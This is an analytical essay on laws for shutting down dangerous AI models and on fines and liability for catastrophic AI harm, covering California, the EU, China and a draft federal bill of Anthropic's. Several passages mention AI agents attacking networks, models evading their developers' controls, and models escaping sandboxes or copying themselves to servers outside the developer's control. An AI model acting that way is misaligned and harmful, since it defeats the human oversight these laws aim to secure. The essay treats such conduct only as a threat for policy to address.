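California's vetoed SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to write a shutdown duty into law. The text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions, that the developer controlled. The developer's safety protocol had to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as it could at a hospital that runs its admissions on the model.

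Companies that rent out large computing clusters had a similar duty to be able to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model.

The developer would have built what people called the kill switch and decided when to use it, although the name suggests that the governor would have controlled it. If the developer broke the law, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the Attorney General could have sued only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but the final text attaches a similar condition only to civil penalties. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) also treats injunctions as generally available.

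Much of the opposition concerned open-weight models. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a group for open innovation in AI, which objected that developers lose control of a model once somebody downloads it. The legislature addressed this objection clumsily, over two amendments. The first, in June 2024, limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but left "a covered model" without that limit, which a later amendment added. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, argues that the earlier drafts were already meant to include the limit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee assured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

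Another objection, which also applied to closed models, came from Fei-Fei Li. Kohler reports that she expected developers to avoid building on a model that someone else could shut down. But a company that sells access to its model over the internet can already cut off any customer, so the duty would have added little to that risk. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, raised a perhaps better objection, that cluster operators would have to predict what a customer intended to do and install a switch for the customer's model.

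Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention the shutdown duty. He objected to the bill's scope, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed a shutdown duty in particular. The idea disappeared from later state bills anyway. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring that they be able to. The subjects that the enacted law requires developers to cover don't include even this disclosure. New York and Illinois did not adopt a shutdown duty either.

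### Why the idea came back in California

The kill switch seemed to lack support when CSIS described the debate in June 2026. The AI agents' attacks that year changed the debate by giving supporters real incidents to point to, where in 2024 they had to argue from scenarios. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders endorsed a slowdown. CalMatters reports that Newsom, under growing public pressure, then asked state agencies how to require a kill switch.

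The federal government had also shown that it could stop a model without an AI law. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic suspended both. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Export law controls what foreigners obtain and has no test for whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe. If officials will stop models anyway, a statute that sets out the grounds for stopping them and the process for appeal protects companies as well as the public.

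California's November report is still only a proposal, but it goes further than SB 1047. The Governor of California says companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters, developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. A demonstration would be much more useful than a written plan, because a verifier could time a drill on a copy of the service and check whether the shutdown also reached copies on cloud partners' servers and agents in the middle of a task.

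UA.News gives the fullest account of the state's order. Officials could issue it if they had evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. It would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. They might, for example, stop a model from running programs but let it keep answering questions. They would have to rescind the order once the danger passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

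CalMatters says the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system, but UA.News mentions no refusal. If the eventual statute requires one, it should set a deadline for companies to reply, because a company that keeps stalling hasn't clearly refused. The state also has to learn of the danger in time. The report proposes cutting the ordinary reporting deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is still too long for a fast attack.

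Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Voters could also decide on a proposed ballot initiative that, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, would allow a commission to issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined. Withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall is also meant to take the model out of use among existing customers. SB 1047 gave officials no such power, but it did require developers to build a shutdown switch. CSIS rightly says that this duty went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the EU AI Act.

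The Commission would normally take several steps before stopping a model, starting with the AI Office requesting documents and evaluating the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. The Office may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding and close the matter. A provider might promise to keep a model away from laboratory equipment until the model has better safeguards.

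Article 93 doesn't expressly require a completed evaluation before withdrawal or recall. The measure must be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could in principle skip some of these stages. The provider normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission decides, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force unless the court suspends it.

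This procedure is much better suited to a model that has been on sale for months, with increasingly concerning test results, than to an attack in progress. Nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission would use the urgency exception. The procedure also leaves a gap for models used only inside a company. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern supply to others, so a company whose unreleased model escaped from a test could argue that it had nothing to withdraw. A request to reduce the risk would fit this case better, if the Act covers such a model at all.

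South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop violating the AI Basic Act. This is narrower than a power to stop dangerous models, since a company can follow the required risk procedures and still build a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's draft and the other federal bills

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a federal bill it had drafted. Anthropic confirmed this but, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic向美议员推介自拟AI安全法案草案* ("Anthropic pitches its own draft AI safety bill to US lawmakers"), would not say how widely it had circulated the text. No member of Congress had introduced the bill, so it has a lower status than even the other proposals.

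CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft bill's conditions for blocking a model's release or use. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The casualty and damage thresholds are the same as in SB 53, but the list of dangers is shorter. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would apparently not qualify, because the draft doesn't list chemical weapons.

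The steps towards a shutdown are as follows:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department assesses the developer and its models.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it tells the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether it agrees. If it does, it asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
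4. A judge grants or refuses the request.

The 72 hours start when the evaluator finishes, so an evaluator who sees something alarming on Monday and completes the work on Friday has until the following Monday. Evaluations are also periodic, so an attack could easily happen between two of them. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* mentions that developers would also have to report critical safety incidents directly to the department.

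The word "imminent" could cause as much trouble as the deadlines. Amodei said in September that agents might take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Even if an evaluator found good evidence of this danger, a judge might well decide that six months away was not imminent, and the court could then act only when little time was left.

The draft would also forbid every other federal department, agency or officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, since the Pentagon banned the company in February 2026 and the export directive followed in June. An administration that disliked a developer would have to prove its case to a judge instead of looking for another agency whose powers it could use. But if the Commerce Secretary refused to act, perhaps because the president wanted no restrictions on AI,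 nobody else in the executive branch could. A safer version would let a second body, such as a panel of scientists, take the evidence to the same court.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is closer to SB 1047 because the company would control the shutdown. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

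Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released. This differs from an emergency power mainly in who bears the burden of proof. The company would have to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it, whereas an emergency power leaves a model available until officials show that it is dangerous. Approval alone would not address a model that became dangerous after release, so the two powers complement each other.

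### China's emergency plans and suspension powers

In February 2025, China added AI security to its national emergency response plan. The plan assigns responsibilities to ministries and local governments but does not specify when an official may switch off a model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares the severity of an AI catastrophe with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. A disaster at that level would kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, which is similar to the American states' thresholds.

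The power to stop a service comes from ordinary regulation. Under the binding Interim Measures, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Under the Cybersecurity Law, authorities can restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident if the State Council approves. Such a restriction would interrupt an attack, but also everything else that uses the network there.

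A Chinese company can ask for administrative review or sue, but the suspension usually stays in force in the meantime. Few companies are likely to sue a regulator whose cooperation they need for their next product filing. Officials can also often get companies to comply without an order. CNA reports that Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules. This is strong evidence that China can hold back a public service, but weaker evidence that it can stop an agent that has already escaped onto someone else's network. Regulators have begun to discuss such escapes. In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape from sandboxes and attack real systems.

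The scholars' draft of March 2024 has more specific emergency rules. In AGORA's translation, developers and providers of "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain size, must activate an emergency plan as soon as an incident occurs. They "may" interrupt operation when necessary and must resume it promptly once the danger is gone. Authorities would prepare their own plan, grade incidents by severity and hold regular drills.

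The draft gives officials little power to order the interruption themselves. They could seize equipment used for illegal AI activities, after a written report and internal approval, and they could suspend a company's business as a penalty for serious violations. Neither power would cover a dangerous model if no one had broken the law. Provincial authorities could also appoint another company to take over computing infrastructure that was at significant risk, but this power is meant to keep the infrastructure running. The draft doesn't apply to free and open-source AI.

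| Instrument | Status | Who stops the model | On what ground | Speed and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | The developer, or a court at the Attorney General's request | Conditions in the developer's protocol, or a violation of the act | "Promptly" for the developer; ordinary appeals from a court order |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | The Commission, through the provider | Necessary and appropriate | Usually at least ten working days; General Court |
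| China, Interim Measures | Binding administrative rules | Regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | No fixed waiting period; administrative review or a lawsuit |
| California's November report | Proposal | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control | At once; court review afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds | After a court decision; ordinary appeals |
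| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Proposal | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | By emergency order |
| China, draft of March 2024 | Scholars' draft | The developer or provider; regulators as a penalty | Necessity, or a serious violation | At once for the developer |

### A spreading cyberattack, hour by hour

Suppose criminals break into hospital and company networks, using a hosted model to plan each intrusion, and the number of compromised networks doubles every three hours. The developer traces the attack to its model when ten networks have been compromised. It closes the criminals' accounts, but they open new ones with stolen payment cards. The developer decides that switching off the whole service would harm its honest customers too much. It tells the authorities six hours after discovering the attack.

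The times below are invented, and either procedure could be faster or slower. The administrative order follows California's proposal, and the injunction follows Anthropic's draft.

| Hours since discovery | Compromised networks | Administrative order | Court injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Developer traces the attack | Developer traces the attack |
| 6 | 40 | Developer informs the state | Developer informs the Commerce Department |
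| 12 | 160 | Official orders a shutdown | Lawyers collect sworn statements |
| 15 | 320 | Model stops | Department applies to the court |
| 21 | 1,280 | Developer challenges the order | Judge hears both sides by video |
| 24 | 2,560 | Judge hears both sides | Judge grants the injunction |
| 27 | 5,120 | Judge confirms or lifts the order | Model stops |

If each compromised network costs its owner $200,000, the damage is about $64 million under the administrative order and just over $1 billion under the injunction. The twelve extra hours allow four more doublings, so the damage is 16 times as great.

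The case is also harder to prove under the slower procedure. When the department learns of the attack, the damage is only $8 million. To meet the $1 billion threshold, its lawyers have to persuade a judge that the damage will keep growing for most of another day. The developer will reply that most victims will have patched their systems by then, and it may be right. Under California's proposal, an official faces the same uncertainty but can act on a preliminary judgment and defend it later.

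If the new statute reused SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the attack would probably fall outside it because the criminals control the model. California would then have no power to stop the attack, however quickly its official could otherwise act.

A court can act faster than in this example. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. If a judge on call signed such an order at hour 18 and the model stopped three hours later, the damage would be $256 million. A federal bill that relies on injunctions should therefore guarantee access to a judge at any hour.

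The speed of the attack matters even more than the procedure. If the number of victims doubled once a day, a twelve-hour delay would increase the damage by only about 40%, and the case for letting an official act alone would be much weaker. If it doubled every ten minutes, the attack would run out of vulnerable targets before anyone could complete the procedure. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which needed no AI, infected most vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. At that speed, only an automatic shutdown or already patched software would help.

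Switching off the model doesn't undo the break-ins either. It stops the agents from planning new ones, but ordinary programs they have already installed will keep running. Victims still have to remove these programs, and they need to know which systems the agents entered.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If the criminals had downloaded an open-weight model and were running it themselves, the official's order to the developer would not stop the attack, even if the developer complied immediately. An injunction would not stop it either, because both kinds of order bind people and companies, and the people who hold the copies may be anonymous or in another country. A downloaded model works without contacting its developer, and a user with the weights and the code could remove any built-in shutdown switch.

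Safeguards in the model are also easy to remove. Brookings noted in 2024 that determined people could remove them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

An order to cloud companies would help against users who rent their machines, but running a copy takes much less hardware than training a model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to cut off a customer only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which meant more than 10^26 operations. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the eight-chip server would need almost 400 years to perform that many, so its operator would not have had this duty.

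Officials can still ask websites to remove the download, which limits new copies, and warn potential victims about the weaknesses that the model exploits. A recall under the EU AI Act could reach law-abiding commercial customers. None of these measures would stop a determined attacker who already has the file. The government's best chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before release, so the power in Anthropic's draft to block a release matters more than the power to suspend use.

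Stolen weights create the same problem, and so would a model that copied itself to servers its developer doesn't control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* lists an AI evading its creators and acquiring resources as one way a catastrophe could happen. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols for such cases. A protocol limited to switching off the developer's own servers would be useless after an escape.

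Open-weight models are also useful in an emergency. CNA reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. If officials had shut down the leading closed models during the attack, defenders with a copy of an open model could have kept working.

### Wrongful shutdown and delay

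A mistaken shutdown can do serious harm. Businesses lose work, hospitals may have to cancel appointments, and security teams may lose a tool they were using against the same attack. In the cyberattack example, suppose a twelve-hour shutdown would cost everyone who relies on the model $100 million. Acting twelve hours earlier would prevent $960 million of damage if the attack really is growing as feared. If p is the chance that it is, the early shutdown is worth its cost when

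p × $960 million > $100 million

or when p is above about 10%. If officials had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they would have to wait in many cases where acting would be better. The calculation leaves out deaths, which would usually strengthen the case for acting. It also assumes that the shutdown would work, so the same official should be much less willing to order one against an attack that uses downloaded copies.

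This reasoning supports acting quickly on weak evidence, but only for a short time. At $100 million per twelve hours, a shutdown as long as the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models would cost $3.8 billion. After two or three days, a judge can hear both sides and experts can examine the logs, so the order no longer needs to rest on one official's first impression. An emergency order could therefore expire after 72 hours unless a court extended it on stronger evidence. California's proposal provides for court review, but according to press accounts, the developer has to seek it. It would be safer to make the state apply for an extension, because a small developer may not be able to afford the lawsuit.

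Political abuse is a more serious worry than honest error. A governor or president could use an emergency order to punish a company that had criticised them or to help a competitor. Anthropic's draft protects against this best, because no official could stop a model without a judge. A law that let officials act without one could keep most of that protection by requiring them to publish reasons within a day, choose the narrowest measure that would work and defend the order in court before it expired. A company could still lose three days of business to an abusive order, but in a fast attack, the victims could lose far more while lawyers prepared an application to the court.

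## Fines and liability for extreme harm

A shutdown order can limit the damage from a dangerous model, while fines punish the company responsible and compensation goes to the people already hurt. A company pays a fine to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Victims usually have to sue for compensation, and they can sometimes win even if the company broke no safety rule.

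Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model skips the outside biological test it promised in its safety framework, and the model turns out to be harmless. The state can seek a fine, but nobody has a loss to sue over. If the developer runs every promised test and a terrorist still uses the model to make a virus that kills thousands, the victims' families have good reason to sue, but the state may have no violation to fine. Even if the developer had broken a rule, the fine would not help the families. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, sends the money to a fund of the Attorney General's office.

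### Maximum fines and who can impose them

All five laws below are binding, though the New York and Illinois acts take effect only on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who imposes it | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No right to damages in the Act itself; victims use other EU and national law |
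| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, in a case that only the Attorney General can bring | No express bar; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, at the Attorney General's request | None for violations of the act |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | A court, in a case that only the Attorney General can bring | None for violations of the act |
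| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $21,000 | Ministry of Science and ICT | No special right in the Act; ordinary civil law |

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's provision on fines for model providers, allows the Commission to fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings and later go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. For a start-up with €100 million, it is 15% of a year's turnover, while the main American state penalties would not apply to that company.

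AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four grounds for a penalty in California: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or the safety framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the same list for New York, and Illinois adds a fifth ground, failing to hire an auditor.

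SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, which could matter more than the size of the cap. If a company skips 10 of its 200 internal safety reviews and a court treats the lapse as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million. If the court counts ten violations, the maximum rises to $10 million in California. In New York and Illinois, if every skipped review after the first counts as a later violation, the maximum could reach $28 million in each state: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine.

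Legislators had considered higher caps on fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier text of RAISE allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) displays that text, so people who look up the New York law may find the earlier version.

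New York and Illinois each have a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to register. A company that did not register for a year would owe each state $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the administrative costs.

South Korea's fines are much smaller and harder to trigger. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds: failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Breaking the safety duty for very large models is not one of them. As Chambers' *A New Era for AI* explains, the ministry can investigate such a breach and order the company to correct it, so the company risks a fine only if it ignores the order. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry will generally defer even investigations during the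 first year. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the ministry can also order a suspension if a service threatens safety. A suspension would hurt a large company far more than the fine.

The Chinese scholars' draft of March 2024 would allow the largest fines. In AGORA's translation, authorities could fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a serious violation. The table lists no fines on managers, but the draft would also let authorities fine those responsible up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time.

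### What a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected fine:

expected fine = chance of punishment × size of the fine

In this example, a company has $20 billion in annual revenue, and the authorities punish half of all breaches, always with the maximum fine. Both the punishment rate and the fines are probably higher than they would be in practice.

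| Fine | Maximum | Share of revenue | Time to earn it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days | $300 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes | $1.5 million |
| California, or first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $500,000 |
| South Korea | $21,000 | 0.0001% | 33 seconds | $10,500 |

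Suppose the company can release a model six weeks earlier by skipping an outside test, and expects to earn an extra $50 million. The expected EU fine is six times that gain, so the company would expect to lose money by breaking the rule. In California, the expected fine is 1% of the gain. The state would need a maximum fine of $100 million to cancel the gain at this rate of punishment. Even if the Attorney General caught every breach, the company would still gain $49 million. The old $10 million cap would not have changed its decision.

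The EU's maximum fine won't always deter a breach either. A company may gain $400 million by releasing early when a rival is about to launch. If the Commission punishes only one breach in ten, the expected fine falls to $60 million, so the company can expect to gain by breaking the rule. Better audits would strengthen deterrence by raising the chance of discovery. They would help much less in California, where the low cap on fines limits deterrence even when discovery is certain.

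The calculation leaves out several risks that would worry a company's lawyers. A developer publicly found to have lied about its biological tests could lose contracts with hospitals and governments worth far more than $1 million. This threat is weaker when customers have few alternatives, and it disappears if the breach stays secret.

A court order taking a model off the market could also cost its developer more than a fine. If the model earns $5 billion a year, a three-month ban would cost $1.25 billion. Gluck lists injunctions among the Attorney General's remedies under RAISE, but the act's section on violations, as Public.Law now publishes it, provides only for monetary penalties. New York's Attorney General could still seek an injunction under a general statute that covers repeated or persistent illegality.

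California's unfair competition law, which Bonta used in his lawsuit against OpenAI, allows injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts have sometimes counted one violation per victim. By that count, the maximum for two million victims would be $5 billion, though a judge could set a much lower figure.

The acts also don't provide for private lawsuits. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations of their acts. California lets only the Attorney General seek the civil penalty but has no such bar. A Californian who lost money might therefore argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the state's unfair competition law. Even if a court agreed, which is uncertain, that law gives private plaintiffs only injunctions and their money back. The bars in New York and Illinois don't stop an injured person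 from suing under ordinary injury law. The California and Illinois acts expressly preserve existing remedies.

### Compensation in the United States

Most American claims for harm from a frontier model would rely on negligence or product liability, which are mainly state law. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A classic test from Judge Learned Hand in 1947 compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the size of that loss.

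Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so a careful company would adopt it. If it cuts the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, and leaving it out is not negligent. Experts on AI risk can easily disagree about these probabilities by a factor of ten, so two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguard.

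The state safety laws can help a victim prove negligence. A jury may well treat a company's breach of its own framework, or an auditor's finding, as evidence of negligence, although a breach does not automatically make the company negligent. The legislature also wrote in SB 53's findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", which a victim's lawyer could quote to show what it expected. Because broken commitments can be used as evidence, companies have another reason to promise little in their frameworks.

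Product liability is often strict, meaning that the maker pays for harm from a defect regardless of how careful it was. This helps victims less when the defect is in the design, because many states then ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design, which is close to the negligence question. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, but this early ruling leaves the question largely open.

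Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has stopped defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. A company whose agent hacks into a hospital's network therefore can't avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Cyberattack victims may also struggle to recover purely financial losses, such as lost sales. American courts generally don't award negligence damages for these losses to people who had no prior relationship with the defendant, unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. In the earlier example of a spreading attack, each compromised network cost its owner $200,000. If most of that was lost business, the developer might never have to pay most of the billion-dollar total, even if it had been careless.

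Some members of Congress want a federal right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue their developers. Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower and concerns hacking by AI agents. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

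### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI models that run in the cloud. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive sets no cap on a company's total liability. Member states apply it through their own laws.

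The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

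Under these rules, a patient injured by a defective model could claim compensation, but a hospital that lost its computers could not, because only individuals can claim and damage to property used only for work doesn't count. Free software developed outside a business is exempt. A company can also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence could be very important for frontier models, because their developers often discover new abilities after release.

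In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier for businesses too. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a company's carelessness caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The hospital therefore has to bring its claim under one of 27 national systems of fault liability, without the presumptions available to its patients.

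### Fault and its exceptions in China

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should apply existing law to AI disputes. Mondaq (2026), which reproduces the Chinese text, calls it the court's first document devoted to such cases. Liability depends on fault unless a law expressly provides a stricter rule. Judges must consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious its potential risks were, what the developer did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

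In China, product liability applies to AI products with a physical form. A worker injured by a defective laboratory robot doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the default fault rule would apparently apply if the robot's AI model gave the worker dangerous instructions through a website. Judges consider national and industry standards, among other things, when deciding whether a physical product was defective, which makes China's recommended standards more important in court.

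If a company controls the relevant logs and refuses to produce them without good reason, a court can accept what the victim says they contain. Under the opinion, a court may excuse an open-source developer who gives away "part" of the code for AI software and openly explains its functions and safety risks. It is not clear that this would protect a company that publishes a complete frontier model.

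The scholars' draft of March 2024 would require the provider of a "critical" AI system, such as a large foundation model, to prove that it was not at fault. If a foundation model's provider knew or should have known that a customer was using the model illegally and failed to act, it would share liability with the customer, and a victim could collect the whole amount from either of them. The draft exempts open-source models from this rule. According to Caixin, the Zhejiang University proposal of October 2026 also tries to define providers' liability for errors made by language models.

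### Proving that the model made the difference

In an extreme case, the hardest thing to prove may be causation. Return to the trial in which 40% of amateurs with the model completed the stand-in procedure, against 15% with only a search engine. Suppose a real attacker used the model and succeeded. Out of every 40 successful attackers with the model, about 15 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is

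(40 − 15) / 40 = 62.5%

American civil courts decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the families could win. If better safeguards had cut the success rate with the model to 28%, the chance that the attacker needed the model to succeed would be (28 − 15) / 28, or about 46%, and the families could lose. The model would still add 13 successes in every 100 attempts, but the company would pay for none of them, because in each case the attacker would probably have succeeded without its help. Courts have faced the same problem with toxic chemicals, and some require evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

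A court could instead make the company pay 46% of the damages in every such case, which would match its contribution on average, but most courts don't do this. California's Supreme Court accepted a related idea in 1980, in a case about DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it. The court let victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer collect from several companies according to their market shares.

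The company's lawyers would challenge the percentages because they come from a harmless experiment with 40 people in each group. They would also ask what the attacker typed. A developer that hosts its own model may have records of the conversations, and the EU and Chinese rules on withheld evidence would help victims get them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, there may be no record.

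### Several defendants

The model's developer may be only one of several parties responsible for a harm. One company might have removed the safeguards, another might have connected the model to laboratory equipment, and a criminal might have given the instructions. New York's RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible.

How much a victim recovers can depend on how the law divides responsibility. In a California negligence case, each defendant can owe all of the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of damages for pain and similar harm. Suppose the victims have $400 million in economic losses and $600 million in other damages, and a jury puts 10% of the blame on the developer. The developer owes the full $400 million but only $60 million of the other damages. If nobody else can pay, the victims don't recover the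 remaining $540 million.

The EU directive is more favourable to victims. If a company's defective product causes damage, the company's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed. This protects victims when the criminal is dead or can't pay, though the company can still argue that its product had no defect and that the criminal alone was to blame.

### Losses larger than the company

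Even victims who prove their case can collect only what the defendant has. If a pandemic killed 10,000 people and courts valued each death at $10 million, damages would total $100 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of that, and its shareholders would not have to pay the rest.

This limit also weakens the company's incentive to prevent the disaster. Suppose the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a safeguard that costs $30 million a year would eliminate it. The expected loss to the public is $100 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. The company's expected loss is only $20 million a year because it can't lose more than it has, so it saves money by not buying the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. The problem is worse for small developers, and a large corporate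 group can recreate it by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Liability is least effective against the worst outcomes. If a loss of control killed most of humanity, no court would be left to award damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies no extra incentive to prevent it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can complement regulation of frontier AI but can't replace it. The example of the $30 million safeguard supports their view, because a safety rule can require the safeguard directly, whatever the company's assets.

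### Strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is a leading proponent of stricter rules. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to pay for harm resulting from that danger even if they had been careful.

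Strict liability is attractive because a jury wouldn't have to decide whether the $20 million safeguard was reasonable. The company would decide that itself, with better information, and would bear the cost if it got the answer wrong. It couldn't defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally lax. It would also have a reason to ask whether it should release a model at all, which courts seldom consider in negligence cases.

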